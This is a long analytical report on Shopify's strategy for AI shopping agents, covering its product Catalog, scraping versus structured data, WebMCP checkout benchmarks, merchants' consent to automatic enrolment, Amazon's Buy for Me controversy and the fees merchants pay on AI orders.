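Payment may affect placement too. In June Shopify described promoted placements as a future way for developers to earn money. According to its documentation, approved developers can now add paid results to a Catalog search and earn commission on the sales.

Shopify is also extending the index to merchants that have not joined it. Shopify's *Global Catalog extension* describes a beta test of "external offers", which are products that Shopify indexes from merchants' own websites. Shopify does not verify this data or track stock, and it tells developers to treat the prices as indicative. Agents must link to the merchant's page and may not offer Shopify's checkout. External offers also cannot appear in the index's paid promoted placements.

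Shopify also sets Catalog's categories, entry rules and limits on reuse. It bans building a lasting database from the results, which makes it harder for a competitor to create a rival index from Catalog. AI companies have other sources of product data, including their own databases and merchants' websites. A developer can also query one Shopify store at a time through its Storefront Catalog, but has to know which store to search.

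## Finkelstein's argument that AI shopping cannot rely on scraping

Shopify built Catalog so that AI services could get product data without scraping merchants' websites. Scraping means using software to copy information from web pages instead of receiving it from the owner in structured form. "You can't just scrape information and expect a great experience," Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told Modern Retail in a January 2026 interview.

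His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A good sale depends on bundles, delivery options, discounts and loyalty terms, as well as the product and its price.
2. Web pages do not give software this information reliably.
3. Merchants can supply it directly.
4. Agents therefore need a direct channel to merchants.

Many people are new to shopping with AI, and Finkelstein also said they would be much more likely to make it a habit if their first or second purchase went very well.

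### When a sale needs more than a price

Someone buying a particular paperback needs to know little more than its price, the delivery charge and whether it is in stock. If the shop sells one edition at one price, an agent can scrape all of that from the page. A camera is harder to sell this way if the shop discounts it when bought with a lens, or gives members a longer warranty.

The experience of Walmart, which does not depend on Shopify, supports the first premise. Its products sold worse through ChatGPT's Instant Checkout than through links to its own website. According to Briefly's *Why Walmart and OpenAI Are Shaking Up Their Agentic Shopping Deal*, which relays a report by WIRED, Walmart executive Daniel Danker explained that Instant Checkout made people buy each item separately, and shoppers feared they would receive five boxes instead of one. But this was a fault in the checkout, and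 shoppers would have had the same worry even if ChatGPT's product data had been perfect.

### What software can get from a page

A crawler copies web pages in advance and stores them, so the stored prices can go out of date. Suppose a shop cuts the price of a coat from $120 to $90 on Friday, but the crawler last visited on Wednesday. If a shopper then asks for coats under $100, an agent that relies on the stored copy will leave this one out.

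An agent that opens the live page sees the new price, but it can still get the total wrong. Suppose another coat costs $100, the page offers 20% off, and a banner offers 10% off a first order. An agent that combines the discounts would quote $72 (100 × 0.8 × 0.9). If the shop allows only one discount per order, the best price is $80. The page may not mention that rule, because the shop's software applies it at checkout. Under UCP, the shop's server would calculate the $80 price.

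Loyalty prices can be even harder to scrape. If a shop shows them only to signed-in customers, a crawler without an account cannot collect them.

Scraping works much better for finding products, because a product's name and specifications rarely change. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) of the University of Mannheim tested this in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* by building four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 offers and giving agents 91 tasks. The tasks included finding every offer for a particular processor and finding the cheapest white Xbox console with at least 512 GB of storage.

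Agents running on four language models tried the tasks in four ways. They searched copies of the shops' pages, clicked through the live pages, used search functions that each shop provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), or used NLWeb, a system in which every shop answers plain-language questions in the same data format.

The researchers scored the answers with F1, which falls when an agent returns wrong products or misses right ones. A perfect score is 1.

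| How the agent got its information | Average F1 | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied pages | 0.77 | 50 seconds | $0.10 |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 53 seconds | $0.10 |
| Each shop's own MCP functions | 0.75 | 62 seconds | $0.27 |
| Live pages | 0.67 | 291 seconds | $0.52 |

Agents did as well with copied pages as with the shops' own structured data. This is the best evidence against a broad reading of Finkelstein's second premise, but the test conditions favored scraping. The crawler could copy every page, and nothing suggests that prices changed between the crawl and the agents' searches. Steiner and colleagues note that on the real web, some sites block crawlers and others have pages that change too often to copy easily. The task categories also did not cover bundles, discount codes or loyalty prices.

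Agents cannot place orders through copied pages either, so the researchers gave the agents using those pages separate functions for filling carts and checking out. On the cart and checkout tasks, these agents averaged 0.86, while agents using MCP averaged 0.92.

A web page about the University of Mannheim study *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* reproduces what the agents received when they searched for a Canon camera. The copied page began with a free-shipping offer, an empty-cart notice and a telephone number before giving the price of €1,399. The structured records put the price in its own field, but one shop called that field `current` and another called it `cost_amount`. One record also described the camera as "In stock" while giving the number left as 0.

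Structured data did not prevent agents from choosing the wrong products. In the researchers' analysis of errors by two of the models, agents using MCP returned 330 wrong products, compared with 96 for agents using copied pages. The agents using copied pages were more likely to miss a suitable product because their search did not find it.

Scraped data can also be structured. The researchers stocked their shops with offers from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, using labels that merchants had put in their pages' code. These labels follow a shared vocabulary, schema.org, that identifies details such as price and brand. A crawler can copy the labelled data along with the text, but the copied data goes out of date just as quickly.

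### OpenAI's trouble with product data

OpenAI never meant to rely on scraping alone for purchases in ChatGPT. When it launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, it told Fortune (2025) that merchants would have the best chance of being recommended if they supplied detailed, current information through product feeds.

Good feeds were hard to produce. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's retail push highlights AI's data integration hurdle*, citing The Information, reported that messy data and a lack of standards were delaying OpenAI's plans. Merchants' systems might list the same product as both in stock and on backorder, or store parts of its price in different places. ChatGPT could then recommend something that the shop could not deliver at the stated price.

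OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout in March 2026. Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026) listed the reported problems as signing up merchants, keeping product data accurate, handling multi-item baskets and including loyalty schemes. Finkelstein had given a similar list two months earlier. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Google Refine Early AI Commerce Strategies*, citing CNBC, added that the feature did not always show current product information.

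Emily Pfeiffer, an analyst at the research company Forrester, agreed with Finkelstein about scraping. "Crawling and scraping is inadequate," she told CNBC, according to Claw Times. She said that data scraped from retailers' websites was often wrong about stock, delivery times and shipping costs.

However, Forrester also found fault with the data merchants supplied. It wrote in *What It Means That The Leader In "Agentic Commerce" Just Pulled Back* that AI services, whether they scraped a shop's website or received a feed, usually had data only on what was for sale on the site, not on how much stock the merchant planned to sell through AI. As a result, ChatGPT offered products that had sold out and others that the merchant had never meant to sell there. Merchants can therefore supply their terms directly, as Finkelstein's third premise holds, but only if their own systems contain the right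 information.

Merchants also have no reason to supply everything a shopper wants to know. A coat maker's feed is unlikely to mention that the sleeves run short, but an independent review might. An agent that used only direct channels would miss the review.

Bad data was only one reason Instant Checkout failed. Futurism, also citing The Information, reported that many people browsed for products in ChatGPT but few bought them there. OpenAI therefore had little incentive to maintain live prices for millions of products.

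OpenAI's next step supported Finkelstein's conclusion about getting product data directly from merchants, but not about checkout. OpenAI announced in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that merchants could send product feeds and promotions through the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Target, Sephora and Best Buy had already joined, and Shopify Catalog supplied the data for Shopify's merchants. But OpenAI also said that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough, and it let merchants take payment on their own websites again, where their rules on bundles and loyalty points already worked.

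### The claim that Catalog doubles conversion

On the earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, Finkelstein cited a Shopify figure that supports the argument. He compared visits from AI searches that used Catalog with visits from general AI searches, where the agent works from "scraped or often outdated information". Marketing Brew's *Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that the Catalog visits converted "2x more", which other reports took to mean twice the rate.

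He repeated the claim in August and, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Shopify Credits AI for 34% Revenue Growth in Q2 2026* (2026), added that AI searches using Catalog converted about 80% better than traditional unpaid search.

Together, the two comparisons make scraping look less bad than the first does alone. If 2% of visits from ordinary search ended in a purchase, the rate for Catalog would be 3.6% (2% × 1.8), and the rate for AI searches using scraped data would be half that, 1.8%. If both comparisons cover the same period and count visits the same way, visitors from AI searches using scraped data were almost as likely to buy as those from ordinary search.

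Finkelstein credited the quality of Catalog's data. According to PYMNTS's *Shopify’s AI Traffic Triples as Shoppers Skip the Search Bar*, he said that Catalog has complete specifications, while scraped listings often lack the details an agent needs to match a request. In PYMNTS's *AI Drove Orders on Shopify Up 13 Times in Q1* (2026), he also pointed to current prices and accurate stock. This is plausible, since a shopper who expects to pay $90 may leave if the price turns out to be $120.

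But Shopify has not disclosed how many visits it compared, what the actual conversion rates were or which AI services the visits came from. It also has not said whether it compared similar products and shoppers, or how it knows which data an AI service used before sending someone to a shop.

Several differences between the two groups could have widened the gap:

- Someone who asks for a suede brush under $15 is ready to shop, and an AI service may answer from Catalog. Someone who asks how to clean suede may get a link to an article on a shop's blog. The first person is more likely to buy, however good the data is.
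- Half of all visits from AI services start on a product page, which is 2.5 times the rate for traditional search. If Catalog's links lead to product pages more often than scraped links do, its visitors start closer to the checkout.
- Catalog leaves out products that the merchant cannot deliver to the United States or Canada. Scraped results may include shops that cannot deliver to the shopper at all.
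- ChatGPT and Copilot have access to Catalog and can show products side by side with pictures. Another chatbot may give only a line of text and a link, and its users may have different habits.

Leaving out products that the shopper cannot buy is a real advantage of structured data. The other differences could produce a gap even if the scraped data were perfect. To separate these effects, an AI company could randomly assign users to get answers to the same shopping questions from either Catalog or web pages. Shopify cannot run that test alone because it sees shoppers only when they reach a store.

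The claim also concerns visits to shops' websites more than purchases inside a chat. Finkelstein said in March that only "about a dozen" Shopify merchants were using agentic commerce technology, because AI applications had given few of them access. The first-quarter figure is therefore evidence about product data and does not show that direct checkout sells more than a web page.

### Why Shopify opened its web pages to agents

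In August 2026, Shopify also used WebMCP to make its merchants' web pages easier for agents to operate. WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a page offer an agent a set of named tools, each with a description and a fixed format for inputs and outputs. Without it, an agent in a shopper's browser has to work out what each button does from the page's code or a screenshot.

Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* (2026) lists ten tools, including `search_catalog`, `show_variant`, `update_cart` and `search_shop_policies_and_faqs`. Shopify turned them on for every store built with Liquid, its standard system for store pages. It also added them to Hydrogen, its toolkit for custom-built stores.

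Suppose a shopper has a clothing shop open in the browser and asks an agent for a blue coat in medium. The agent searches the shop's products, displays the coat in the right colour and size, and adds it to the cart, all on the page where the shopper can watch. At first, the agent could only take the shopper as far as the checkout.

Shopify extended the tools to the checkout on 28 September. McSaveney (2026), in *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on*, reports that an agent could then change the delivery address, choose a shipping option and apply a discount code. Southern (2026), in *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*, adds that it could also place the order once the buyer had confirmed it. For the $100 coat with two discounts, the agent can now try the code and read the shop's own total of $80.

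This fits Finkelstein's argument, although it looks like a reversal. WebMCP is a direct channel through a web page rather than a form of scraping, because the shop's page supplies its information in a structured form. But it weakens the case that agents need a separate channel such as UCP, at least when the shopper is already on the shop's website.

Shopify engineer Yoav Weiss explained the decision in the company's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026). He wrote that an agent can contact a shop's server, show part of the shop inside its own application, or work beside the shopper on the shop's website. Shopify supports all three, but Weiss considers the last especially important because merchants keep their branding and customer relationships. Search Engine Journal quotes Google's Chrome team making a similar point, that with WebMCP "the agent is a guest on your platform."

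Weiss also cited consent as a reason. Many checkouts need the buyer to enter or agree to something before the sale goes through. An agent that clicks through a page might not recognise that point, while a WebMCP tool can return a message that the buyer must act.

Shopify also had commercial reasons. ChatGPT was already sending buyers to merchants' own stores, so agents were likely to reach those pages whether or not Shopify prepared for them. Purchases there still go through Shopify's checkout, and Loupia (2026) noted in *Shopify ouvre son checkout aux agents IA dans le navigateur* that the September change covered Shop Pay.

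WebMCP cannot replace Catalog because it works only once the agent has reached a shop. To find the blue coat among millions of stores, the agent still needs a search engine or a product database. Shopify's *Web MCP tools* says that agents can use the tools only in browsers based on Chromium, the software behind Chrome and Edge. That excludes Safari, which accounted for 24.3% of browser use in New Zealand in September, according to McSaveney's article.

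Few shoppers seem to have used WebMCP at first. Blend Commerce, an agency that works with Shopify stores, described its use after the rollout as "very low". In *WebMCP and Agentic Commerce*, written for the industry group MACH Alliance, Zufelt (2026) wrote that WebMCP solves a real problem but that people overestimate its effects.

### Shopify's checkout benchmark

Shopify tested WebMCP against browser automation, in which an agent operates a page made for people. Each method made 60 attempts at a checkout.

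| | WebMCP | Browser automation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per attempt | 10.3 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
| Successful attempts | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

WebMCP was about 2.7 times as fast and cost 58% less. Speed matters because the shopper may be watching, and Weiss admits that agents often work through a page more slowly than the shopper would.

The difference in success could be due to chance, since there were only four failures in 120 attempts. If the two methods were equally reliable, each failure would be about as likely to fall in one group as in the other, so all four would fall in the same group roughly one time in eight. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare small counts, gives a probability of about 0.12. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as clear.

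A larger test by the company nekuda, *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It gave agents 49 tasks on eight websites. WebMCP succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 84% to 94% for agents that used screenshots or page code. It was also three to four times as fast and cost at most a third as much. However, nekuda reports 2,352 runs, while its description of ten methods with three attempts at each task implies 1,470.

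The agents using browser automation were on the live page, where they could see the current price, so neither test compares fresh data with scraped data. The results show that pages designed for people slow agents down, which is a different problem from the stale prices and missing details that Finkelstein described.

### Whether better models will close the gap

A more capable model may need less help to read a page. In the Mannheim study, agents running on GPT-5 already scored higher on vague requests, such as finding compact keyboards that suit remote work on a laptop, when they clicked through live pages (F1 score of 0.78) than when they used the shops' MCP functions (0.65). But the agents took 641 seconds per task on live pages, compared with 119 seconds through MCP.

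Weiss accepts that models will improve, but replies that "no one wants to mow their lawn with a jet engine". He wants simple models, perhaps running on the shopper's own device, to be able to handle purchases. If he is right, structured tools will save time and money even when the best models no longer need them.

Research from Microsoft and Pennsylvania State University suggests that good tools helped strong models too. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks on simulated websites, including a shop. Functions that people had written for those sites raised GPT-5's success rate from 36.5% to 49.9%. The smaller GPT-5-mini gained more, rising from 19.3% to 38.9%. On the shopping tasks alone, GPT-5's rate rose from 25.1% to 33.2%.

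Tools written by a model did not help in the same way. GPT-5's success rate fell slightly, from 52.9% to 50.9%, when it used tools written by GPT-5-mini. Lou and colleagues concluded that such tools reliably help only models weaker than the one that wrote them. This favours tools that come from the shop itself, as Shopify's do.

The same results are also a warning for Shopify, because a better-designed browsing agent helped at least as much as a set of tools. The 52.9% came from a different browsing agent that used no special tools, and it beat the 49.9% that GPT-5 reached with the human-written functions. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do even better on ordinary pages.

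However good models become, they cannot find Friday's price in a copy of a page saved on Wednesday, or a members' price on a page that does not show it. To get these prices, an agent has to visit the page again, sign in with the shopper's account or ask the shop's server. All of these are possible without Shopify Catalog, and an agent in the shopper's own browser can already do the first two.

### Shopify's interest in the answer

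Shopify gains if AI companies decide they need structured data, because it controls one of the largest collections of it. Finkelstein could still be right, and the evidence from Walmart and Forrester came from outside the company. But Shopify chose which conversion figures to publish, and nobody else can check them.

An agent that searches Catalog gets Shopify's version of a merchant's listing, although Finkelstein said that agents need to speak directly with merchants. Shopify's models fill in some details from the same text and pictures that a scraper could copy. Price and stock data are Catalog's clearest advantage over scraping because they come from the merchant's Shopify account.

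Shopify itself takes the "external offers" in Catalog from merchants' websites but does not vouch for their prices. In practice, it relies on web pages to find products but not to guarantee prices.

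## Merchants' consent: automatic enrolment and Amazon's Buy for Me

AI shopping services differ in whether they ask merchants before listing their products. Microsoft required shops that use PayPal or Stripe to apply for Copilot Checkout. Shopify enrolled its merchants automatically, but notified them and let them opt out. Amazon's Buy for Me feature listed products from brands' websites, including some Shopify stores, without notifying the brands.

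### Shopify's notice of 12 January

The day after the UCP announcement, Shopify told sellers that from 26 January shoppers could buy their products directly in AI channels, including AI Mode, ChatGPT and Copilot. Ina Steiner (2026), in *Sellers Look to Opt Out of Agentic Checkout*, reported that some sellers scrambled to find out whether they could refuse. One, who sells "anti-AI" art, wrote on the social network Bluesky, "There should be a way to turn this off by January 26th."

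Other sellers objected that a chatbot would handle the sale and keep them out of the conversation, but they would still have to deal with returns.

Steiner asked Shopify why it had not let sellers opt in instead. A spokesperson did not explain why, but said that Shopify would enable merchants "following an opt-out period" and that they could switch channels on and off in the admin. Aeolidia, an agency that advises online shops, told merchants that the setting would appear once the channel launched, which would mean the artist could not refuse in advance.

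The rollout seems to have taken longer than the notice suggested. Noriega (2026), in *Shopify's New Rules for AI Shoppers (May 2026)*, dates the automatic activation of Agentic Storefronts to late March, and says some merchants received orders through ChatGPT before they knew the channel was live. By then, ChatGPT was sending buyers to the merchant's own store to pay, so for that channel Shopify's default determined only where products appeared.

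### The controls in late 2026

The main setting on Shopify's Agentic page, "Allow Shopify to manage for me", is on by default. Bily's *Shopify AI channels*, a software vendor's summary of Shopify's help pages, explains that this setting activates every available channel and turns on direct checkout wherever a channel supports it. It also enrols the store in future channels. A merchant who turns the setting off can make these choices separately.

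| What the merchant wants to stop | Control | What still happens |
|---|---|---|
| One AI channel using its Catalog data | Turn off Catalog access for that channel | Sharing can continue for up to seven days, and web crawlers may still find the products |
| Purchases inside a channel | Turn off direct checkout | The products still appear, and buyers pay on the merchant's website |
| Enrolment in future channels | Switch to manual management | Existing channels stay on unless the merchant turns them off |
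| One product appearing in AI channels | Mark it "Unlisted" | The product also becomes harder to find in search engines and the store's own search |
| Inclusion in Shopify Catalog | None | Shop and the store's own search can still use the data |

The warning about unlisted products comes from Sellsletter (2026), a news site for online sellers. Google and Meta can also receive products through their older Shopify sales channels, so a merchant who wants to leave their AI services may have to change settings there as well.

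The default for future channels took effect on 8 September, when Shopify added Meta. *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (Manic, 2026) reports that Shopify shared eligible stores' products with Meta on launch day. In October, Shopify moved its knowledge base for agents into the admin, where it publishes a store's policies and contact details by default (Southern, 2026, *Shopify Moves AI Agent Knowledge Base Into Merchant Admin*).

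Google changed its approach in September too. Its general instructions describe an application form for UCP checkout, but it emailed Shopify merchants to say that their products now qualified. *Google Merchant Center Notifications For Native Checkout* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the email: "Eligible products are automatically included. There's nothing for you to set up." Merchants who preferred to sell on their own websites could turn the feature off in the Shopify admin.

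*Agentic Commerce for Shopify* (Hutt, 2026) says that automatic enrolment in Google's checkout covered eligible US stores selling to US customers, though it had not reached all of them. Google notified merchants after switching the checkout on. Microsoft, by contrast, had promised Shopify's merchants a window to opt out before enrolment.

### How Buy for Me placed orders

Amazon introduced Buy for Me in 2025. In Amazon's description, a shopper who searches its app for a brand may see products from other websites in a section labelled "Shop brand sites directly". Some link to the brand's website, a feature called Shop Direct. Others have a Buy for Me button, which works as follows:

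1. The shopper checks out in the Amazon app, using the address and card in their Amazon account.
2. Amazon's AI agent enters the encrypted payment and delivery details on the brand's website.
3. The brand receives the order from an unfamiliar email address containing "buyforme.amazon" and sends a confirmation.
4. The brand ships the product and handles any questions or returns.

The agent used the shop's ordinary website, so Amazon did not need the brand to build a connection or agree to anything. The brand could therefore make a sale without knowing that Amazon had advertised its product.

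### What the brands complained of

Angie Chua, who runs the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio, had avoided selling on Amazon since founding the company in 2016. Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026) reported that she discovered Amazon's listings of her products in late December 2025 through unusual orders in her Shopify account. Several orders were for products that had sold out or that she no longer made, so she had to cancel and refund them. One listing showed trousers instead of a vinyl sticker. Chua said Amazon had turned brands like hers into "drop shippers", suppliers that send out goods another shop has sold.

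Amanda Stewart, founder of the children's clothing company Mochi Kids, found her catalogue of 4,000 products on Amazon. She had received about 16 orders through Buy for Me since November. An independent brand she stocks, which forbids its retailers to sell on Amazon, had seen its goods there and asked her why. Stewart had to explain that she had not listed them.

Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York, sells to other shops through a password-protected part of her website. Those shops pay wholesale prices and no sales tax, but must first submit a certificate. Gorin said she bought one of those products through Buy for Me. If ordinary shoppers could do the same, she might owe tax on the sales, and her retail customers would see her wholesale prices.

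Sarah Burzio, another stationery seller, did not object at first. "We were getting customers," she said in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026). She changed her mind when customers began complaining about listings that did not match the products.

Chua's survey of affected brands drew 145 responses, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that more than 180 small businesses had contacted her. They used Shopify, Wix, Squarespace and WooCommerce, among other platforms. The two groups probably overlap, and people with a complaint are more likely to respond, so neither figure measures the share of listed brands that minded.

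### Amazon's reply and what changed

Amazon said that it was testing both features, that they helped businesses reach new customers, and that feedback had been positive. It offered to remove any business that asked by email. Chua emailed to be removed, but found that Amazon had left incomplete listings with jumbled titles. She feared these would draw searches away from her own website.

Amazon later expanded the programme. According to a statement in eCommerce Badassery's *368. Amazon Doubling Down on Shop Direct & Buy for Me Programs*, Shop Direct includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 merchants, and Buy for Me is available for tens of millions of them. *Agentic commerce defaults* (Neely, 2026) reports that in late September 2026 businesses still had to notice their listings and email Amazon to leave.

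That same month, Amazon blocked Meta's new AI agent, Muse, from its store. Amazon complained that Meta had not told it about the agent and that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, McSaveney reports. Amazon said outside agents should respect a company's decision about whether to take part. Neely, a technology consultant, pointed out that Amazon did not hold its own agent to that standard when the agent bought from other shops.

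Amazon opened a free portal for outside merchants in autumn 2026. *Amazon Shop Direct* (Schock, 2026) describes how a merchant creates an account, confirms that it owns its website and sends Amazon its catalogue. So far the portal works only for US customers. It should reduce errors like the one involving Chua's sticker, because merchants supply the data themselves, but it does not oblige Amazon to ask for consent from merchants who have not signed up.

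### Shopify's "Robots & Agent policy"

Shopify had objected to this kind of buying before the complaints began. In July 2025 it added a "Robots & Agent policy" to each store's robots.txt, the file that gives crawlers instructions. Shopifreaks' *Shopify & Amazon block agentic AI bots and begin the war* (2025) reproduced the text, which opened with "Checkouts are for humans". The policy prohibited automated scraping, "buy-for-me" agents, and "any end-to-end flow that completes payment without a final review step". Developers were to use Shopify's Checkout Kit instead.

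Amazon was already testing Buy for Me, so the policy seemed to prohibit its feature by name. But its wording can also mean that such agents are acceptable if someone reviews the order. Amazon could argue that its customers review their orders in the Amazon app.

The policy also had little force, because a crawler that obeyed every instruction in robots.txt would behave as before. Grigorik, the Shopify engineer, wrote at the time that the change "doesn't add or remove any rules for bots or agents". According to Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025), he called it a comment for "curious humans" who read the file.

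When Modern Retail asked Finkelstein in January 2026 whether Buy for Me violated the policy, he replied, "I can't speak to that." He also declined to discuss Amazon's strategy, saying "It's an open web", but added that Shopify had a better way. He did not explain why he wouldn't answer. Saying yes would have raised the question of what Shopify planned to do about it, and Shopify probably lost little money from the orders, since they still went through its merchants' checkouts.

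Shopify has since introduced a measure that does affect agents. From May 2026, bots that do not identify themselves with a digital signature face its strictest limits on how often they can contact a store, according to Shopify's *Bots and agents should identify themselves via Web Bot Auth* (2026). This slows unsigned agents, but signed agents still do not need the merchant's agreement.

*Feature request*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, says that the robots.txt file now contains newer rules for AI crawlers, and that merchants lose some of them if they replace the file with their own version. The poster wanted to add a line refusing the use of a store's content for AI training, but could not do so without giving up Shopify's rules.

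It is unclear whether the 2025 sentence is still in the file, but Shopify has kept its main condition. McSaveney quotes Shopify's instructions for browser agents that place orders through WebMCP, which require the agent to show the buyer the order and total and "get their permission to place it". The agent cannot change the items at checkout or enter a new card number. All these safeguards protect the buyer. Merchants did not have to turn the feature on, and Shopify's documentation does not describe a way to turn it off.

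### Whether merchants decide where their products appear

Finkelstein told Modern Retail that merchants decide in the Shopify admin where their products show up in AI tools. This is largely true for the AI channels on the Agentic page, because each channel has its own switches.

He also told Modern Retail that merchants could stay out of Catalog if they wished. But as of late 2026, Shopify's help page reads: "You can't opt out of Shopify Catalog itself." Shopify may have changed the rule after the interview. Merchants also have no documented way to refuse browser agents, and Shopify's settings could not keep Chua's products off Amazon.

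Shopify also treats some outside merchants much as Amazon does. Like Amazon's Shop Direct, Catalog's "external offers" link to the websites of shops that have not joined. When an agent uses Shop MCP to buy from a store outside Shopify, the buyer has to approve the purchase but the store apparently does not. Buy for Me works similarly.

### For and against enrolment by default

The argument for automatic enrolment is that small sellers gain reach without doing any work. If Shopify required merchants to sign up, a candle maker who works alone and never opens the Agentic page would not appear in Copilot, but a large competitor with a marketing team would. Shopify's merchants can also leave more easily than the brands on Amazon could, because they have a switch in their own admin and can see which orders came from an AI channel.

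Hutt, who earns commissions from Shopify, advises most US stores to leave Google's checkout on, but says this is his judgement and the evidence does not yet prove it. He would turn it off for shops that have agreed minimum prices with wholesalers, sell regulated goods, or depend on local delivery.

The argument against automatic enrolment is that merchants who don't opt out haven't necessarily agreed to take part. Emi Moon, a digital artist whose whole Shopify catalogue appeared on Amazon, told Modern Retail that she wanted such programmes to be "opt-in versus opt-out". Her complaint was about Amazon, but it also applies to a Shopify merchant who missed an email. Shopify's *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service*, last updated in July 2026, treat a merchant's continued participation after Shopify adds a channel as acceptance of that channel's terms. A merchant could therefore be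 bound by an agreement with Meta without having read it.

Those terms leave the merchant responsible for the sale, including any problems that the channel's checkout causes. Suppose a shop sells engraved pens and has added a box to its checkout for the name to engrave. The terms warn that such additions may not appear in an AI channel, and leave the merchant to decide whether to turn the channel off. If the shop does not notice, it may receive an order with no name and have to write to the buyer or refund the money.

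Under the same terms, Shopify keeps its licence to use a merchant's product material after the merchant leaves, and AI companies keep the rights Shopify has passed on to them. Noriega adds that several unnamed platforms have signalled that they may recommend a shop less often if it opts out of direct checkout. If that is true, merchants who opt out would lose some of the reach that is meant to justify enrolling them automatically.

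Automatic enrolment is easier to justify for showing products than for selling them. A listing that links to a merchant's website brings in a visitor, who then buys under the merchant's own rules. When a customer checks out inside a chat, the merchant has to fulfil an order placed on a screen it may never have seen. Shopify already has separate switches for the two, so it could keep listings on by default and ask merchants before turning on checkout.

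## The pickaxe strategy: how Shopify is paid and whether it can be bypassed

Shopify earns most of its revenue when merchants make sales, so it can profit from AI shopping without knowing which AI application will succeed. In January 2026 Vanessa Lee, its vice-president of product, said the company was "building the pickaxes for this gold rush of creativity", BetaKit reported. A shop that sells pickaxes in a gold rush can make money regardless of which miners find gold.

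The comparison suits Shopify's partnerships because Google, Microsoft and OpenAI compete for the same shoppers, and Shopify connects its merchants to all three. Finkelstein told Modern Retail that month that Shopify did not know which application consumers would use most. The merchant terms for Agentic Storefronts also allow Shopify, the AI companies and the merchants to work with competitors.

In other ways the comparison fits poorly. A miner pays for a pickaxe before digging, but Shopify earns little from an AI channel unless someone buys something there. Shopify also competes for shoppers with OpenAI and Microsoft, even as it supplies them with product data. It runs the Shop app, which it lists alongside ChatGPT and Copilot as an AI channel, and it ranks the products in the index that ChatGPT and Copilot search.

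The tools are also expensive to make. Morningstar's *Shopify Squeezed by AI Compute Costs, Pre-Holiday Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) reported that Shopify expected revenue to grow by a low-thirties percentage in the fourth quarter of 2026, but gross profit by only a high-twenties percentage. It attributed the difference to the cost of building AI into merchants' daily work. Much of the spending may therefore have little to do with shopping through chatbots.

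### What Shopify earns from an order

Each additional order brings Shopify another payment fee, wherever the buyer found the product, but leaves the merchant's monthly subscription unchanged. Those fees are part of merchant solutions revenue, which made up $2.15 billion of Shopify's $2.84 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *Shopify Q3 2025* (2025). That was about three-quarters of the total, up from 72% a year earlier. Rijo reports that fixed subscriptions were worth $230 million a month at the end of September 2026, which would be a little under a fifth of that quarter's revenue.

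In the same quarter, Shopify took in $3.742 billion on $119.1 billion of merchant sales:

3.742 ÷ 119.1 = 3.14%, or $3.14 for every $100 sold.

After direct costs such as processing fees, about $1.49 of that was left as gross profit.

Shopify does not publish its revenue from AI orders. At Shopify's average revenue per dollar of orders, $1 billion in AI orders would bring in about $31 million. The gain would be smaller because the average includes subscriptions and some buyers would have ordered from the merchant's website anyway.

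### A $100 order in a shop and in a chat

The fee for an order depends on the merchant's plan. First Pier's *Shopify Pricing and Fees* lists 2026 rates for online card payments from 2.9% plus 30 cents on the Basic plan to 2.15% plus 30 cents on Shopify Plus. On Basic, a merchant pays $3.20 for a $100 order on its own website.

In January 2026, OpenAI charged Shopify merchants 4% of each sale made through its Instant Checkout, on top of Shopify's fees. The Information first reported the charge, citing a Shopify spokesperson, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. OpenAI then confirmed it to Forrester, according to the firm's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*.

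| Plan | Fees on a $100 website order | Fees on a $100 ChatGPT order | What the merchant kept from the ChatGPT order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $3.20 | $7.20 | $92.80 |
| Grow | $3.00 | $7.00 | $93.00 |
| Advanced | $2.80 | $6.80 | $93.20 |
| Shopify Plus | $2.45 | $6.45 | $93.55 |

The extra $4 mattered most for products with thin margins. If a Basic merchant spent $85 on buying and shipping the goods, the order would leave a profit of $11.80 on the website but $7.80 in ChatGPT, a third less. Forrester advised merchants to allow for the fee in their prices or keep low-margin products out of chats. It also noted that the combined fees were still about half of what Amazon takes.

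Finkelstein told investors in early 2026 that "the economics are the same as if the transaction happened in the online store", according to The Keyword's *Shopify says AI agents will not bypass its checkout systems*. That was true for Shopify, which received $3.20 either way. The Keyword took the remark to be about merchants, but their economics were different because they paid OpenAI another $4.

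Google and Microsoft were not charging a commission, though Retail Brew's *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee* (2026) described Gemini and Copilot as free "for now". Shopifreaks' *Shopify confirms a 4% fee on sales made through ChatGPT* (2026) suggested that merchants might prefer the free services, which would leave ChatGPT with fewer products to sell. But merchants already pay much more than 4% to be found on other platforms, so the fee might not have deterred many.

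The 4% charge ended when Instant Checkout did. That spring, The Paypers reported that merchants paid only the standard processing rates on orders from Agentic Storefronts. In October 2026, however, Shopify's terms still provided for channel fees, perhaps after a free trial. If Shopify charged 4% and the buyer returned a $100 order, the merchant would get back the $4 but not the $3.20 card processing fee. The terms leave open whether an AI company would receive part of the channel fee.

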